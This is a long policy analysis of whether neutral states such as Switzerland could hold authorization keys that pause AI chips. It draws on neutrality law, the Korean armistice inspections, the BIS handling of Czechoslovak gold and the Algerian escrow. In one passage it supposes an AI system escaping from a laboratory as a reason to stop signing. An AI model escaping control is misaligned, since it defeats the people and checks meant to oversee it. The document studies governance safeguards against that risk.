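A neutral that gives one side permission also finds it hard to control how that side uses it. Early in the First World War, Britain cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph cable. This slowed diplomacy between Berlin and Washington, so in 1916 President Wilson, whose country was still neutral, let the German embassy send coded messages over the American cable. In 1917 the British, who were spying on that cable, deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany promised to support Mexico if it tried to recover territory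 from the United States. The telegram helped bring the Americans into the war. A key holder that authorized one country's chips for medical research would have no better way than Wilson had of knowing what else the chips were used for.

Companies already cut off individual military customers. In 2025 Microsoft ended the access of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, to some of its cloud services. The Hague rules on neutrality apply to states, so Microsoft's decision did not test them. But if a neutral government cut off similar services to one side in a war between states and kept them running for the other, it would struggle to justify the restriction as impartial.

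The United States and several other governments have held that a neutral may favor the victim of an illegal attack, which is called qualified neutrality. On that view, a key holder could stop the aggressor's chips and leave the victim's running. Tang rejects this and argues that outsiders start with a duty to be neutral even when they think one side is fighting illegally. Other scholars disagree and consider neutrality optional under the UN Charter. Qualified neutrality would be of little use in a war between the United States and China. Two legal scholars quoted in the ETH report see a practical role for it only when the Security Council has identified the aggressor, and either country could veto that.

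### An equal refusal with unequal effects

A refusal to sign that applies equally to every chip can still change which side has more compute. In an invented example, State A has 75 units of AI compute and State B, its enemy in a war, has 15. The lock is missing from 5 percent of A's chips and 40 percent of B's, perhaps because B makes many of its own. When the signatures stop, A is left with 3.75 working units and B with 6.

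| | Compute before | Share without the lock | Compute during the pause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 75 units | 5% | 3.75 units | 95% |
| State B | 15 units | 40% | 6 units | 60% |

The soft pause has reversed the balance of compute between two countries at war. A had five times as much as B, and now B has 1.6 times as much as A. If the rest of the world owns another 10 units, all with locks, the world total falls from 100 to 9.75, a cut of just over 90 percent, so the pause has still worked as designed.

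Because A starts with five times as much compute as B, B has more unlocked compute whenever its unlocked share is more than five times A's. If A's share is 5 percent, B's must be above 25 percent.

The key holder could not fix this without breaking the equal treatment that made its refusal defensible. To restore A's five-to-one lead, it would have to let A run 30 units against B's 6 by signing for 26.25 units of A's locked chips and none of B's. A device-independent signature cannot do that, and using any other kind would look like taking sides. The world would then have 36 of its 100 units running, which would end the soft pause. It would be better to bring the two unlocked shares close together before the scheme began, but B would have to cut its unlocked chips from 6 units to 0.75, and those are the chips it would most want in a war.

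### Form or effect?

The law mostly allows a neutral to refuse both sides even if the refusal hurts one more than the other. State A would say that a refusal is not impartial if it would lose 95 percent of its compute and its enemy 60 percent. But Article 9 requires a neutral to apply its restrictions impartially and doesn't mention their results. In 1915 Austria-Hungary complained that American arms were reaching only its enemies, because the British navy blocked shipments to Austria-Hungary and its allies. The US secretary of state, Robert Lansing, replied that a neutral had no duty to even out the advantages of the belligerents. American arms makers were profiting from the trade, so the United States had a motive to read the law that way. But if neutrals did have such a duty, they would have to adjust their rules after every battle.

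Swiss practice in the Ukraine war followed the same logic. In June 2022 the Swiss Federal Council rejected a German request to pass about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition on to Ukraine, along with German and Danish requests concerning Swiss-made armored vehicles. It cited the War Materiel Act, which barred exports to countries at war, and the principle of equal treatment under the law of neutrality. Since Switzerland could not send such goods to Ukraine itself, it would not let Germany or Denmark do so. The rule formally applied to Russia as well, but in practice it disadvantaged Ukraine, because Russia was not seeking Swiss ammunition.

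The same day, the Council allowed Swiss companies to go on selling weapon parts to arms makers in Germany and Italy, even though the finished weapons might reach Ukraine. It normally approves such sales if the Swiss parts make up less than half of the product's value. The Council called the sales compatible with the law of neutrality, although it did not allow Swiss ammunition to go to Ukraine.

In March 2026, Switzerland stopped issuing new arms licenses to countries in the Iran war. The decision changed things only for American buyers, because Israel and Iran had not received final licenses for years, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government suspends arms exports to US* (2026). Nobody in the Swiss government suggested softening the decision for that reason. Defense minister Martin Pfister said he did not fear a backlash, because Washington knew the principles of Swiss foreign policy.

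Effects still matter in deciding whether the rule of equal treatment applies. The Swiss foreign ministry's fact sheet *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (EDA, 2026) says that limits on private arms exports must be equal only for goods relevant to the war. In a purely naval war, for instance, Switzerland could supply one side with equipment for ground troops. The ETH report suggests judging a neutral's minor cyber operations in a related way, by how large their impact was and whether they gave one belligerent an advantage. The Dutch government has said that a neutral must avoid acts that could be deemed to favor one side.

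Under those tests, the timing of a refusal and the reasons for it could decide whether it is compatible with neutrality. If the key holder stops signing after an AI system escapes from a laboratory, it can point to a cause outside the war. If it stops in the week that A launches an offensive, A will suspect that the offensive was the real reason, even if the refusal affects both sides equally. The preamble to the naval convention of 1907 also says that a neutral should not, in principle, change its rules during a war except to protect its own rights.

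This is a reason to bind the neutral to conditions fixed in peacetime, but only if neither belligerent can trigger them alone. Suppose the treaty requires the neutral to stop signing when a majority of five governments asks, and three of the five are allies of B. The neutral would then be carrying out B's war policy by following its rules.

A neutral state would also find it hard to stop signing when war broke out. The ETH report suggests that permanent neutrals put suspension clauses into agreements on cyber cooperation, so that they can stop helping if a partner goes to war. That works for sharing intelligence, because withholding it helps nobody. But a key holder could safely stop signing only under a 2-of-3 threshold, and only while the other two holders kept signing.

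### The overflight test

Swiss practice on military flights would be a more troublesome precedent. During the Iran war, the government judged American requests by the purpose of each flight, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland refuses two US requests for flyovers linked to Iran war* (2026). It would allow flights carrying the wounded and flights clearly unrelated to the conflict. If requests exceeded the normal number and officials couldn't establish their purpose, the government would refuse them. Between 5 and 23 March the United States made 11 requests. Swissinfo's *Neutral Switzerland denies airspace for US military flights to Iran* (2026) reported that Switzerland approved four, the United States withdrew one, and a request from the United Arab Emirates also failed.

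A device-independent signature could never pass that test, because the same signature authorizes chips that run weather forecasts and chips that run targeting software. If Swiss lawyers treated signing like opening the airspace, Switzerland would have to stop signing whenever a country with covered military chips went to war. Under 3-of-3, the Iran war alone would then have shut down the world's covered chips for weeks, for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

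The drafters of a treaty on the keys could prevent this by stating that the weekly signature is a public service open to all, like the telegraph, and not military support. That would settle the matter among the treaty's parties, but a belligerent outside the treaty could still object.

Swiss export licenses offer a more workable model. During the Iran war, the government left existing licenses in force but told a group of experts from three ministries to keep reviewing them and to watch exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Evelyne Schmid, a professor of international law at the University of Lausanne, told Swiss television that the authorities could also suspend or revoke existing licenses. The default was to let existing trade continue until someone found a link to the fighting. A key holder could adopt the same default, but if it found a link, it would have to stop every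 chip or none.

### The law Switzerland has just loosened

Swiss arms makers lost business because of equal treatment. European buyers began to avoid them after the refusals over Ukraine, according to Swissinfo's *How should a neutral country like Switzerland handle arms exports*. Parliament responded by revising the War Materiel Act, and voters approved the revision on 29 November 2026 with 54.3 percent of the vote, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026).

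The revised Act favors 36 partner states, including the United States, Japan and many European countries, but not China. The Swiss government says a partner at war may still receive Swiss war materiel if it does not use the materiel in that war and the law of neutrality permits the sale. Buyers will no longer always need Swiss consent to pass weapons on, though Switzerland can still require it for reasons of neutrality, foreign policy or security. The Federal Council may also depart from the licensing criteria in exceptional cases. Keaten (2026) notes in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* that direct deliveries to Ukraine remain forbidden.

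According to the foreign ministry's fact sheet, the duties of neutrality continue to apply however parliament or the voters change the War Materiel Act, and they never covered goods irrelevant to the war. Revill reported for Reuters that the Social Democrat Daniel Jositsch said during the parliamentary debate that the new rules meant Switzerland was no longer neutral, which goes too far as a matter of law. But in a war between the United States and China, Switzerland could license equipment for American forces stationed far from the fighting, while China would not qualify for the same exception. Beijing would therefore have reason to want equal treatment written into the key treaty, where a change to the Act could not affect it.

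## What have neutral states achieved as go-betweens and supervisors?

Neutral states have a decent record of carrying messages between enemies but a poor record of supervising limits on those enemies' weapons. Switzerland has done both. It has represented the United States in Iran since 1980, and from 1953 it helped supervise a ban on bringing military reinforcements into Korea, where the inspections lasted less than three years. The Korean ban is the closest precedent for neutral states policing a limit on AI computing power.

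### How a state becomes a protecting power

A protecting power is a state that represents one country's interests in another country where the first has no diplomatic presence. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a government that has closed its embassy may give this role to a third state, but only one that the host country accepts. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963 has the same rule for consulates. Switzerland can offer its services or wait for a request, "provided that all those involved agree", according to the FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*.

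The two sides can use different go-betweens. The United States chose Switzerland to represent it in Tehran, while Pakistan has long represented Iran in Washington.

Most of the work is consular. Swiss diplomats help stranded or imprisoned Americans, handle their paperwork and pass messages between the governments. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 add a wartime role closer to supervision, in which a protecting power's delegates may visit prisoner-of-war camps and talk to the prisoners without a guard listening. But the state that runs the camps must approve the delegates, and warring states have appointed protecting powers under these rules in only a handful of conflicts since 1949. The ICRC now makes most of these visits. A delegate who finds that guards are beating prisoners can complain to the camp commander and report home, but cannot order anyone to stop.

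### The American mandate in Iran

During the Second World War, Switzerland held 219 mandates for 35 governments, according to Swissinfo. It held seven by Swissinfo's more recent count, made after two Saudi mandates ended in 2023. They include representing Iran's interests in Egypt, Canada's in Iran, and Russia's and Georgia's in each other's capitals. Swiss diplomats call the American mandate in Iran the "crown jewel". According to the FDFA's *Representations* (2026), it dates from 21 May 1980, a few weeks after Washington cut relations over the hostages in its Tehran embassy.

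Switzerland delivers Washington's official messages to Tehran, sometimes with an explanation of the context, according to Swissinfo's *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* The Swiss foreign ministry says almost nothing else about how this works, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and from the American and Iranian governments.

The best-known success came in January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States sent an encrypted fax to the Swiss embassy in Tehran urging Iran not to escalate, and the Swiss ambassador took it to the foreign minister. More messages followed in both directions. Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq but killed nobody, and the crisis eased. American officials gave the Swiss some of the credit, but Iran had its own good reasons to avoid a war, and nobody can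 say how much the messages helped. The United States and Iran also exchanged prisoners that year. The Swiss foreign ministry says its good offices contributed to the deal, according to Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing*.

Iran said it gave the United States 72 hours' notice before attacking Israel with drones and missiles in April 2024. Washington said that word came through the Swiss only once the attack was under way, Swissinfo reported, and the Swiss ministry declined to comment. A messenger has to keep such exchanges confidential or lose its clients. A key holder could not work in secret, because both rivals would want to see every signature as soon as it was made.

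Switzerland had less success opening a channel for trade. In 2020 it set up a payment system through which companies could sell food and medicine to Iran if the United States approved the contracts. The system processed six deals. Banks stayed away because they feared American fines, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Swissinfo he suspected the system had been dormant for years. He also thought the Swiss sanctions on Russia in 2022 had made the Iranian government nervous about leaving money in Switzerland. Even so, $6 billion of unfrozen Iranian funds passed through the Swiss National Bank in 2023.

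The war of 2026 was the hardest test of the message channel. On 15 January, while holding the mandate, Switzerland formally protested to Iran's ambassador about violence against demonstrators, according to FDFA's *Statement situation in Iran*. In February it hosted two rounds of talks in Geneva between the United States and Iran, with Oman mediating. The talks failed, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Two days later the Swiss ministry said the channel was still working in both directions, according to Al-Monitor's *US-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says* (2026).

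On 11 March the ministry closed the embassy because of the danger. According to SpaceWar, the ambassador and five Swiss colleagues left Iran by land, but the ministry promised to keep the line open. On 27 April the embassy was still closed, though staff were preparing a gradual return, according to FDFA's *Representations in Switzerland* (2026).

By summer other states had taken over much of the diplomacy. At talks on the Bürgenstock on 21 and 22 June, Qatar and Pakistan mediated and Switzerland supplied the venue as "facilitator", according to Iran Herald's *Switzerland welcomes "constructive progress" made in US-Iran talks*. The Americans and Iranians agreed on a 60-day timetable for reaching a final deal and set up their own communication line to avoid incidents in the Strait of Hormuz. In early August the Swiss ministry said it was still in contact with both governments about possible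 negotiations, according to *Швейцария поддерживает контакты с США и Ираном, сообщил МИД страны* (2026), from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

Daniel Moeckli, who heads the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that the Swiss channel was one of many between the two countries and might have lost some of its momentum. Larger states can also mediate without Switzerland, as China did in 2023 when it brokered the deal that restored relations between Iran and Saudi Arabia. Switzerland had represented each of them in the other's capital for years.

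Still, the mandate has lasted 46 years, through sanctions, assassinations and open war, probably because it threatens nobody. The Swiss decide very little, and a government can ignore a message it dislikes. Holding an authorization key is a different kind of responsibility, because refusing to sign would deprive both countries of most of their AI compute, whether or not they liked the reason. Swiss diplomats' decades of practice at receiving and passing on official messages would partly prepare them for a rule-bound role, but they have had no practice at acting on the messages themselves.

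Because an embassy can close, as this one did, a key holder should also be able to do its whole job without staff in either rival's capital.

### When one side says no

In 2022 Ukraine wanted Switzerland to look after its citizens in Russia, and the two governments agreed on a mandate. According to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*, the Swiss foreign ministry confirmed this on 10 August and said that Russia would have to consent. Russia refused the next day. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Ivan Nechayev, said that Switzerland had "lost its neutrality" by joining the Western sanctions and could be neither a mediator nor a representative, according to TASS's *Switzerland cannot represent Ukrainian interests after losing neutrality*. He said that Moscow had already told the Swiss this, and that their talks with Kyiv showed they did not care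 about Russia's interests.

Switzerland's sanctions did not breach the law of neutrality, but that made no difference to Russia. Russia also applied its argument inconsistently. Switzerland was then representing Russian interests in Georgia and Georgian interests in Russia, so Moscow apparently considered it neutral enough when the arrangement suited Russia. The United States agreed to a Swiss mandate in Venezuela in 2019, but Venezuela did not approve it and gave no argument for refusing.

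In a newer example, the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, reopened a diplomatic office in Pyongyang at the start of November 2026, and South Korea hoped it would help with contacts to the North, according to Euronews' *Switzerland restores diplomatic presence in North Korea* (2026). The same month, Switzerland sanctioned a North Korean children's camp over its alleged involvement in moving children out of Russian-occupied Ukraine. On 25 November North Korea gave the head of the office 48 hours to leave, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea expels Swiss diplomat over sanctions weeks after office reopening* (2026). The Swiss government had argued that its sanctions were separate from its commitment to dialogue. Two days before the expulsion, Kim Jong Un had accepted the credentials of a new ambassador from Sweden, which belongs to NATO and routinely applies EU sanctions.

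These refusals suggest that Beijing and Washington would each judge a candidate's neutrality by whether the arrangement still served their own interests, rather than by a legal definition, and would justify the decision afterwards. China could already cite Swiss sanctions policy if it wanted to object to Switzerland.

The harder problem is that a rival may accept a key holder and later change its mind. A protecting power loses its mandate as soon as the host state withdraws consent. If the United States or China could dismiss a key holder as easily, either could do so in the week before a pause. A treaty would need a stricter rule. For instance, it could require both countries to agree to a dismissal, and have the old holder keep signing or withholding authorizations until the chips have accepted its successor's key.

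### The commission in Korea

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in reinforcements. Each side could still bring up to 35,000 troops a month into its half of the country to replace the same number leaving, and could replace worn-out aircraft, armored vehicles, weapons and ammunition one for one with items of the same type and effectiveness.

During the Korean armistice talks, the United Nations Command, the American-led force fighting for South Korea, wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. North Korea and China objected, and in December 1951 they proposed inspections by neutral nations instead, at a few agreed ports of entry. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, describes the bargaining over who counted as neutral. The UN Command proposed Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. The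 other side proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The Americans would not accept the Soviet Union, so in May 1952 each side dropped one country from its list.

The Korean armistice defined neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet satellites, Poland and Czechoslovakia, qualified. They joined Sweden and Switzerland on the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, to which each country appointed one senior officer. In 1952 the Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, warned his colleagues that Switzerland would be the neutral of one of the belligerents. The Swiss government accepted only after stating in writing that it would act for both sides and would not take orders from the side that had picked it.

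The commission first met on 1 August 1953. It had twenty inspection teams, each with four officers, two from each camp's nominees. Ten teams were stationed at ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and ten mobile teams stood by to investigate reported violations.

Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, reconstructs what happened next from the officers' accounts. In the North, inspectors had to give two hours' notice, could check only the shipments that the North Koreans announced, and could not see original documents. At the border town of Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. The head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, visited the railway station at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, with a party of about thirty and found many boxes of apples. American officials believed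 that the weapons were coming in elsewhere.

Commission members friendly to North Korea also noticed the obstruction. Czechoslovakia's internal reports complained of false information and too little help from the North Koreans, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*.

The mobile teams were meant to deal with such cheating, but the commission could not agree on how to use them. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju, where it believed the North had smuggled in crated jet fighters after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members resisted, and the team left late. It found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's flight log to learn whether the fighters there had arrived after the armistice, but the base commander refused to show it. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that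 the planes had been there during the war. The Swedes and the Swiss would not sign that, so the commission reported nothing.

Even abstaining amounted to taking sides. According to Zala and colleagues, whenever Switzerland abstained, the two members nominated by the North outvoted Sweden. The Swiss therefore repeatedly voted with the Swedes and looked like advocates for the side that had nominated them, which they disliked a good deal. A key holder would face the same problem more acutely, since it would have no way to abstain.

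The South at first reported more openly than the North, but in April 1954 it imposed similar restrictions. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, never regarded the commission as neutral. Around the new year of 1955, his police chief advised the Polish and Czechoslovak officers to leave the country because he could not guarantee their safety.

### How the inspections ended

By then the Americans wanted the commission gone. The political scientist Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, explained that it had become "worse than useless" to them because it could not stop the North from rearming but held back the American response. In May 1956 the US government told its allies that they should soon take steps to abolish it, according to the newspaper report *Korean Truce Supervision* in Papers Past.

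On 31 May the UN Command announced it was suspending the commission's inspections in the South. It said the North had filed 162 reports on combat equipment, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969. It did not mention its own restrictions on the inspectors. In a later report to the United Nations, it called the suspension a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The armistice required both sides to agree to any change, and the North had not agreed. But nobody could enforce that rule, and by 12 June all the remaining teams from the North and South were back in Panmunjom, the commission's headquarters on the armistice line.

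A year later the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, which allowed the United States to bring nuclear arms into South Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the commission to condemn this. Sweden and Switzerland replied that the matter was outside the commission's mandate, and the commission again took no action.

The Swedes and the Swiss wanted to leave the commission, and one Swedish general had called for its abolition as early as April 1954. But the Americans were pressing them to go, and leaving on American terms would have made them look like American agents to Beijing and Moscow. Switzerland had worried that joining would damage its neutrality, but it stayed because leaving could damage it too. A neutral key holder could find resignation just as awkward. Under a 3-of-3 threshold, resigning before a successor is ready would stop the chips, which at least one government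 would probably welcome.

The commission failed as a supervisor but later did fairly well as a go-between, and both sides came to like it once it could no longer inspect anything. South Korea's chief of staff thanked the Swedes in July 1957, weeks after the weapons ban ended. The small delegations that remained at Panmunjom showed that the armistice still existed and gave the two sides someone to talk to. After North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegation heads used their contacts with the North to try to mediate. Zala and colleagues credit the commission with helping to prevent further escalation in those years.

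North Korea forced the Czechoslovak delegation to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission out in 1993, after Czechoslovakia broke up, and the Polish delegation in 1995. Poland kept its seat and sent officers through South Korea. North Korean guards watched from outside when the commission held its 3,000th meeting in 2007, according to Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007). Swiss and Swedish officers were still at Panmunjom on the armistice's seventieth anniversary in 2023.

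### Would splitting the keys between camps work any better?

If the United States and China copied the Korean formula, each would pick two key holders. With a 3-of-4 threshold, either camp could stop the chips alone by refusing to authorize them, while with a 2-of-4 threshold, either camp could keep them running alone. This would avoid the deadlock of 1953, but only because the threshold would settle in advance which camp wins a disagreement. Both governments could work this out beforehand, and the one that expected to lose would refuse to sign.

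A fifth holder from neither camp would have the deciding signature under 3-of-5 if the other four split evenly. A second Korean commission, for prisoners of war who refused to go home, had a similar structure, with the same four states as members and India as chairman and fifth member. That commission also split, but in January 1954 India returned the remaining prisoners to the sides that had held them. India could act because it had the casting vote and its own troops were guarding the camps. One case about prisoners is weak evidence about computing power, but it suggests that an even number of members, as well as bad faith, hampered the Korean armistice inspectors.

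### The reply that nobody can obstruct a signature

Supporters of an authorization key can fairly say that the inspectors in Korea failed for a reason that would not apply to a key holder. The inspectors had to get into railway stations that North Korea controlled, whereas a key holder could sign, or decline to sign, from an office in Geneva. A government that expelled the key holder's diplomats would gain nothing, because its chips would still require the signature. If Russian data centers had run on such chips in 2022, Russia would still have needed the Swiss key even if it had declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

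Delay would also have a different effect with a chip lock. While the commission in Korea argued about the Uiju airfield, the fighters stayed where they were, so a government that wanted to rearm had good reason to prolong the argument. Under a 3-of-3 threshold, the chips would stop running if a dispute kept any one holder from signing.

This is a strong reply, but it covers only the act of signing, and the chips must first have locks. Grafström thought that effective control in Korea would have needed a hundred or so inspection sites on both sides instead of five. The equivalent today would be every factory that can make an advanced AI chip and every data center large enough to matter. A state that wanted unlocked chips could make them in an undeclared plant, which only inspectors could find. The inspectors would depend on the host state for access, as the planned Red Cross inspections of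 ships bound for Cuba in 1962 would have.

A discretionary key holder would also have an access problem, because the laboratories would choose which test results and incident reports to show it. The North Koreans only presented trains whose contents matched the paperwork, and a company with billions at stake could prepare its evidence just as carefully. A rule-bound holder would avoid this problem, but any expert panel advising the governments would face it.

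The Korean inspections ended when the UN Command withdrew from them, believing that the other side was cheating and that the commission was stopping the UN side from catching up. If the United States came to believe that China was running a large stock of unlocked chips, it would have the same motive to leave, and having a keyholder in Geneva sign authorizations would not remove that motive. Leaving would take longer than it did in Korea, however. The UN Command gave the inspectors ten days to get out of the southern ports. Engineers would need far more time to disable well-made locks on millions of installed chips, and it would be easier to order new chips without locks and wait for the old ones to wear out.

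## What happened when neutral parties held assets for rivals?

The inspectors in Korea never held anything the two sides wanted. Other neutral parties have held gold or money for rivals, usually safely. But in three of the four cases below, the assets ended up where the strongest government involved wanted them. In the fourth, Algeria in 1981, both rivals wanted the exchange to go through.

### The Czechoslovak gold

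As the German threat grew in the 1930s, Czechoslovakia's central bank kept much of its gold in London. It held some at the Bank of England in its own name and the rest there through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based bank for central banks. According to the BIS's own history, governments founded it in 1930 to handle German reparations, and the governors of the Bank of England, the Bank of France and the German Reichsbank all sat on its board.

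German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. According to *The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler’s war machine* (2013), an article hostile to the BIS, soldiers forced the Czechoslovak bank's directors, under threat of death, to issue two orders. One was for the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes of gold to a Reichsbank account, and the other was for the Bank of England to transfer the almost 27 tonnes it held directly.

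The BIS obeyed, and on 21 March it asked the Bank of England to move gold worth about £5.6 million from the BIS's No. 2 account to its No. 17 account. According to the Bank of England's war history, the Bank was fairly sure whose gold this was, although it was "no business of theirs". About £4 million of it went to Dutch and Belgian banks and the rest to buyers in London, Quinn (2013) reported in *The Guardian*. The Bank of England handled sales for the Reichsbank even though the British government had frozen Czechoslovak assets, according to Jones (2013).

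That freeze, imposed by a government that had taken a side, did stop the second order. The same frightened directors had issued both orders in proper form, but a neutral bank carried out the first.

Britain could not easily have blocked both. The treaties that set up the BIS protected its assets from seizure by any government, even in wartime. In May the Labour MP Arthur Henderson complained in parliament that the BIS had in effect recognized Germany as the lawful ruler of Bohemia and Moravia, contrary to British policy. The chancellor, Sir John Simon, referred him to the convention and charter of 1930, as Hansard's *HC Deb 25 May 1939 vol 347 cc2531-2W* (1939) records. The government maintained that its treaty commitments prevented it from interfering with the BIS's orders. A treaty that shielded a key holder from its host government would likewise prevent the host from lawfully stepping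 in if the holder made a terrible mistake.

In June, the Bank of England hesitated over another sale of Reichsbank gold for the BIS and asked Simon about it. He wanted legal advice first, but the BIS complained that payments were due the next day, and the Bank went ahead without waiting for the lawyers. A holder of compute authorization keys would face a similar deadline every Monday.

The BIS now writes that the March order came under duress, "as it later transpired", but newspapers at the time reported that German soldiers were in Prague. After war broke out, the BIS declared that it would not do business that benefited one belligerent at another's expense. It still accepted interest from the Reichsbank in gold, and investigators later found that the Germans had looted 3.7 tonnes of it from the Belgian and Dutch central banks. The BIS returned that amount in 1948. An Allied conference had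 called for the bank's abolition in 1944, but European central bankers talked the governments out of it.

### Duress behind a valid order

The BIS could check that the order came from the right bank, in the right form and with the right signatures, but it could not tell from the paper whether the signers were free to refuse. A valid digital signature likewise shows that somebody used the secret key, but not whether that person was coerced.

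A key holder that must follow instructions from others could have to act on coerced ones. Suppose a treaty lets a majority of five governments pause the chips by sending notices, and three do so. Six months later, an army seizes the capital of one of the three and forces its foreign minister to withdraw the notice. The key holder's staff in Geneva know from news reports that the minister was coerced, but the withdrawal is authentic, so the treaty requires them to start signing authorizations again.

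Treaty drafters could make this harder to exploit. The Czechoslovak directors were all in Prague, within reach of the same soldiers, so a treaty could require a second signature from an official stationed abroad. It could also set up duress codes, agreed words that look routine but warn the recipient that the sender is acting under threat. An occupier can still threaten an ambassador's family, and one who knows about duress codes will demand the genuine wording.

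A waiting period would also help, at least with gold, since the BIS could have held the bars for a month with little harm to anyone honest. With chips, the harm depends on which instruction is delayed. A key holder that waits before obeying a stop notice must keep signing through what may be a real emergency, and one that waits before obeying the notice's withdrawal leaves hospitals and banks without computing power for longer.

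Somebody could instead decide who speaks for an occupied or divided country. Under section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, the US secretary of state already certifies who may give orders about a foreign government's money in American banks. According to SIGAR (2024), the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, the State Department used this procedure for Venezuela during the dispute over the country's presidency, and later for Afghanistan. A similar certificate would have blocked the order from Prague. But the procedure leaves the decision to one government, which under a treaty on compute keys might be one of the rivals. A neutral panel could issue the certificates, but it would then have the discretion that the rule-bound role was supposed to avoid.

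A weekly signature has one advantage over gold. The BIS had already transferred the gold by the time parliament discussed the move. But if someone coerces a key holder into signing, the chips run for only one more week, and the holder can refuse to sign the following Monday if it has regained its freedom.

### The Algerian escrow

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages in November 1979, and the United States froze Iran's assets. A year later the two governments were close to trading the hostages for the assets, but neither would go first. Algeria, which represented Iran's interests in Washington, brokered the Algiers Accords of January 1981 and supplied an escrow agent, a party that holds property until someone meets an agreed condition.

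On 20 January the United States moved Iranian assets from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the overseas branches of American banks into an account at the Bank of England. The account was in the name of Algeria's central bank, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *A15 doc 802-T-Award (20 August 1986)*. The account held just under $8 billion. Once the Algerian government certified that the 52 hostages had safely left Iran, its central bank was to tell the Bank of England to pay.

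The agreement also let either country back out before Algeria certified the departure. If the United States gave notice, Algeria had another 72 hours to certify. If Algeria did not do so, or if Iran gave notice, the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* required the Algerian central bank to return everything to the United States.

Most of the pressure to settle came from the end of President Carter's term at noon on 20 January, after which Iran might have to start negotiating again with Ronald Reagan. The hostages' plane took off minutes after Reagan's inauguration, Algeria certified the departure, and the money moved the same day. About 3.7 billion dollars repaid Iran's bank loans, 1.4 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed debts, and Iran got the remaining 2.9 billion or so.

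Algeria had to apply a rule that was easy to check, because anyone could count 52 people boarding a plane. It would be much harder to verify that a laboratory had lost control of an AI system. A condition such as "both governments have sent a notice" would be closer to Algeria's, though a government could send its notice under duress.

The deal also separated holding the money from deciding when to pay it out. The Bank of England held it, and the Algerian government made the finding on which payment depended. The United States also bound its own institutions through Carter's order, published by the Office of the Federal Register, which empowered the Treasury to compel officials and the New York Fed to take part in the escrow. An authorization scheme could divide the roles as Algeria and the Bank of England did, with one body certifying that the conditions for a pause exist and another holding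 the key.

A second escrow account, in the Netherlands, paid Americans who won claims against Iran at a tribunal in The Hague. A treaty published by the Dutch government (1981) gave this account a single purpose and made the banks running it immune from lawsuits over that task. This immunity was safer than the one the BIS had, because it covered only one narrow job. The United States and Iran still had no diplomatic relations in 1996, but they used the 1981 banking arrangement again for a 70 million dollar settlement, recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996).

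The arrangement did fail in one respect, because Iran stopped topping up the Dutch account in late 1992. It had promised to do so whenever the balance fell below 500 million dollars, and the tribunal confirmed in 2000 that it was in breach. The escrow agent could pay out the money it held but could not make Iran add more. A treaty on authorization keys would likewise have trouble enforcing any promise that a rival had to carry out repeatedly, such as fitting locks to each new generation of chips.

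### The Fund for the Afghan People

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, American financial institutions held about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves. The United States froze the money, and in 2022 it sent half, $3.5 billion, to a new foundation in Geneva, the Fund for the Afghan People. The Fund keeps its money in an account at the BIS, which this time has no say over payments, according to the U.S. Treasury (2022).

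The Afghan Fund's four trustees are an American Treasury official, a Swiss diplomat, and two Afghan economists, Anwar ul-Haq Ahady and Shah Mehrabi. The fund lists Ambassador Leitner as the current Swiss trustee. As ambassador in Tehran, he carried the American message to Iran's foreign minister in January 2020.

The board can make a payment only by unanimous vote, though a trustee may abstain without blocking it. As SIGAR noted, this gives every trustee a veto, including the American. The United States had also chosen the two Afghan trustees. The State Department objected to the word "chosen" and said it had "identified" and "certified" them, but SIGAR saw no difference. Switzerland can also block a payment, but it needs the American trustee to agree or abstain before one can be made.

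Both American departments say that money can return to the Afghan central bank only when the bank is free of political interference, has proper controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, accepts outside monitoring, and has undergone an independent assessment of its needs. At the time of SIGAR's report, the bank's top three officials were sanctioned Taliban leaders. SIGAR asked what freedom from political influence would mean under such a government and suggested that Congress require more specific criteria. While the criteria remain vague, the party with the veto can decide for itself whether the bank has met them.

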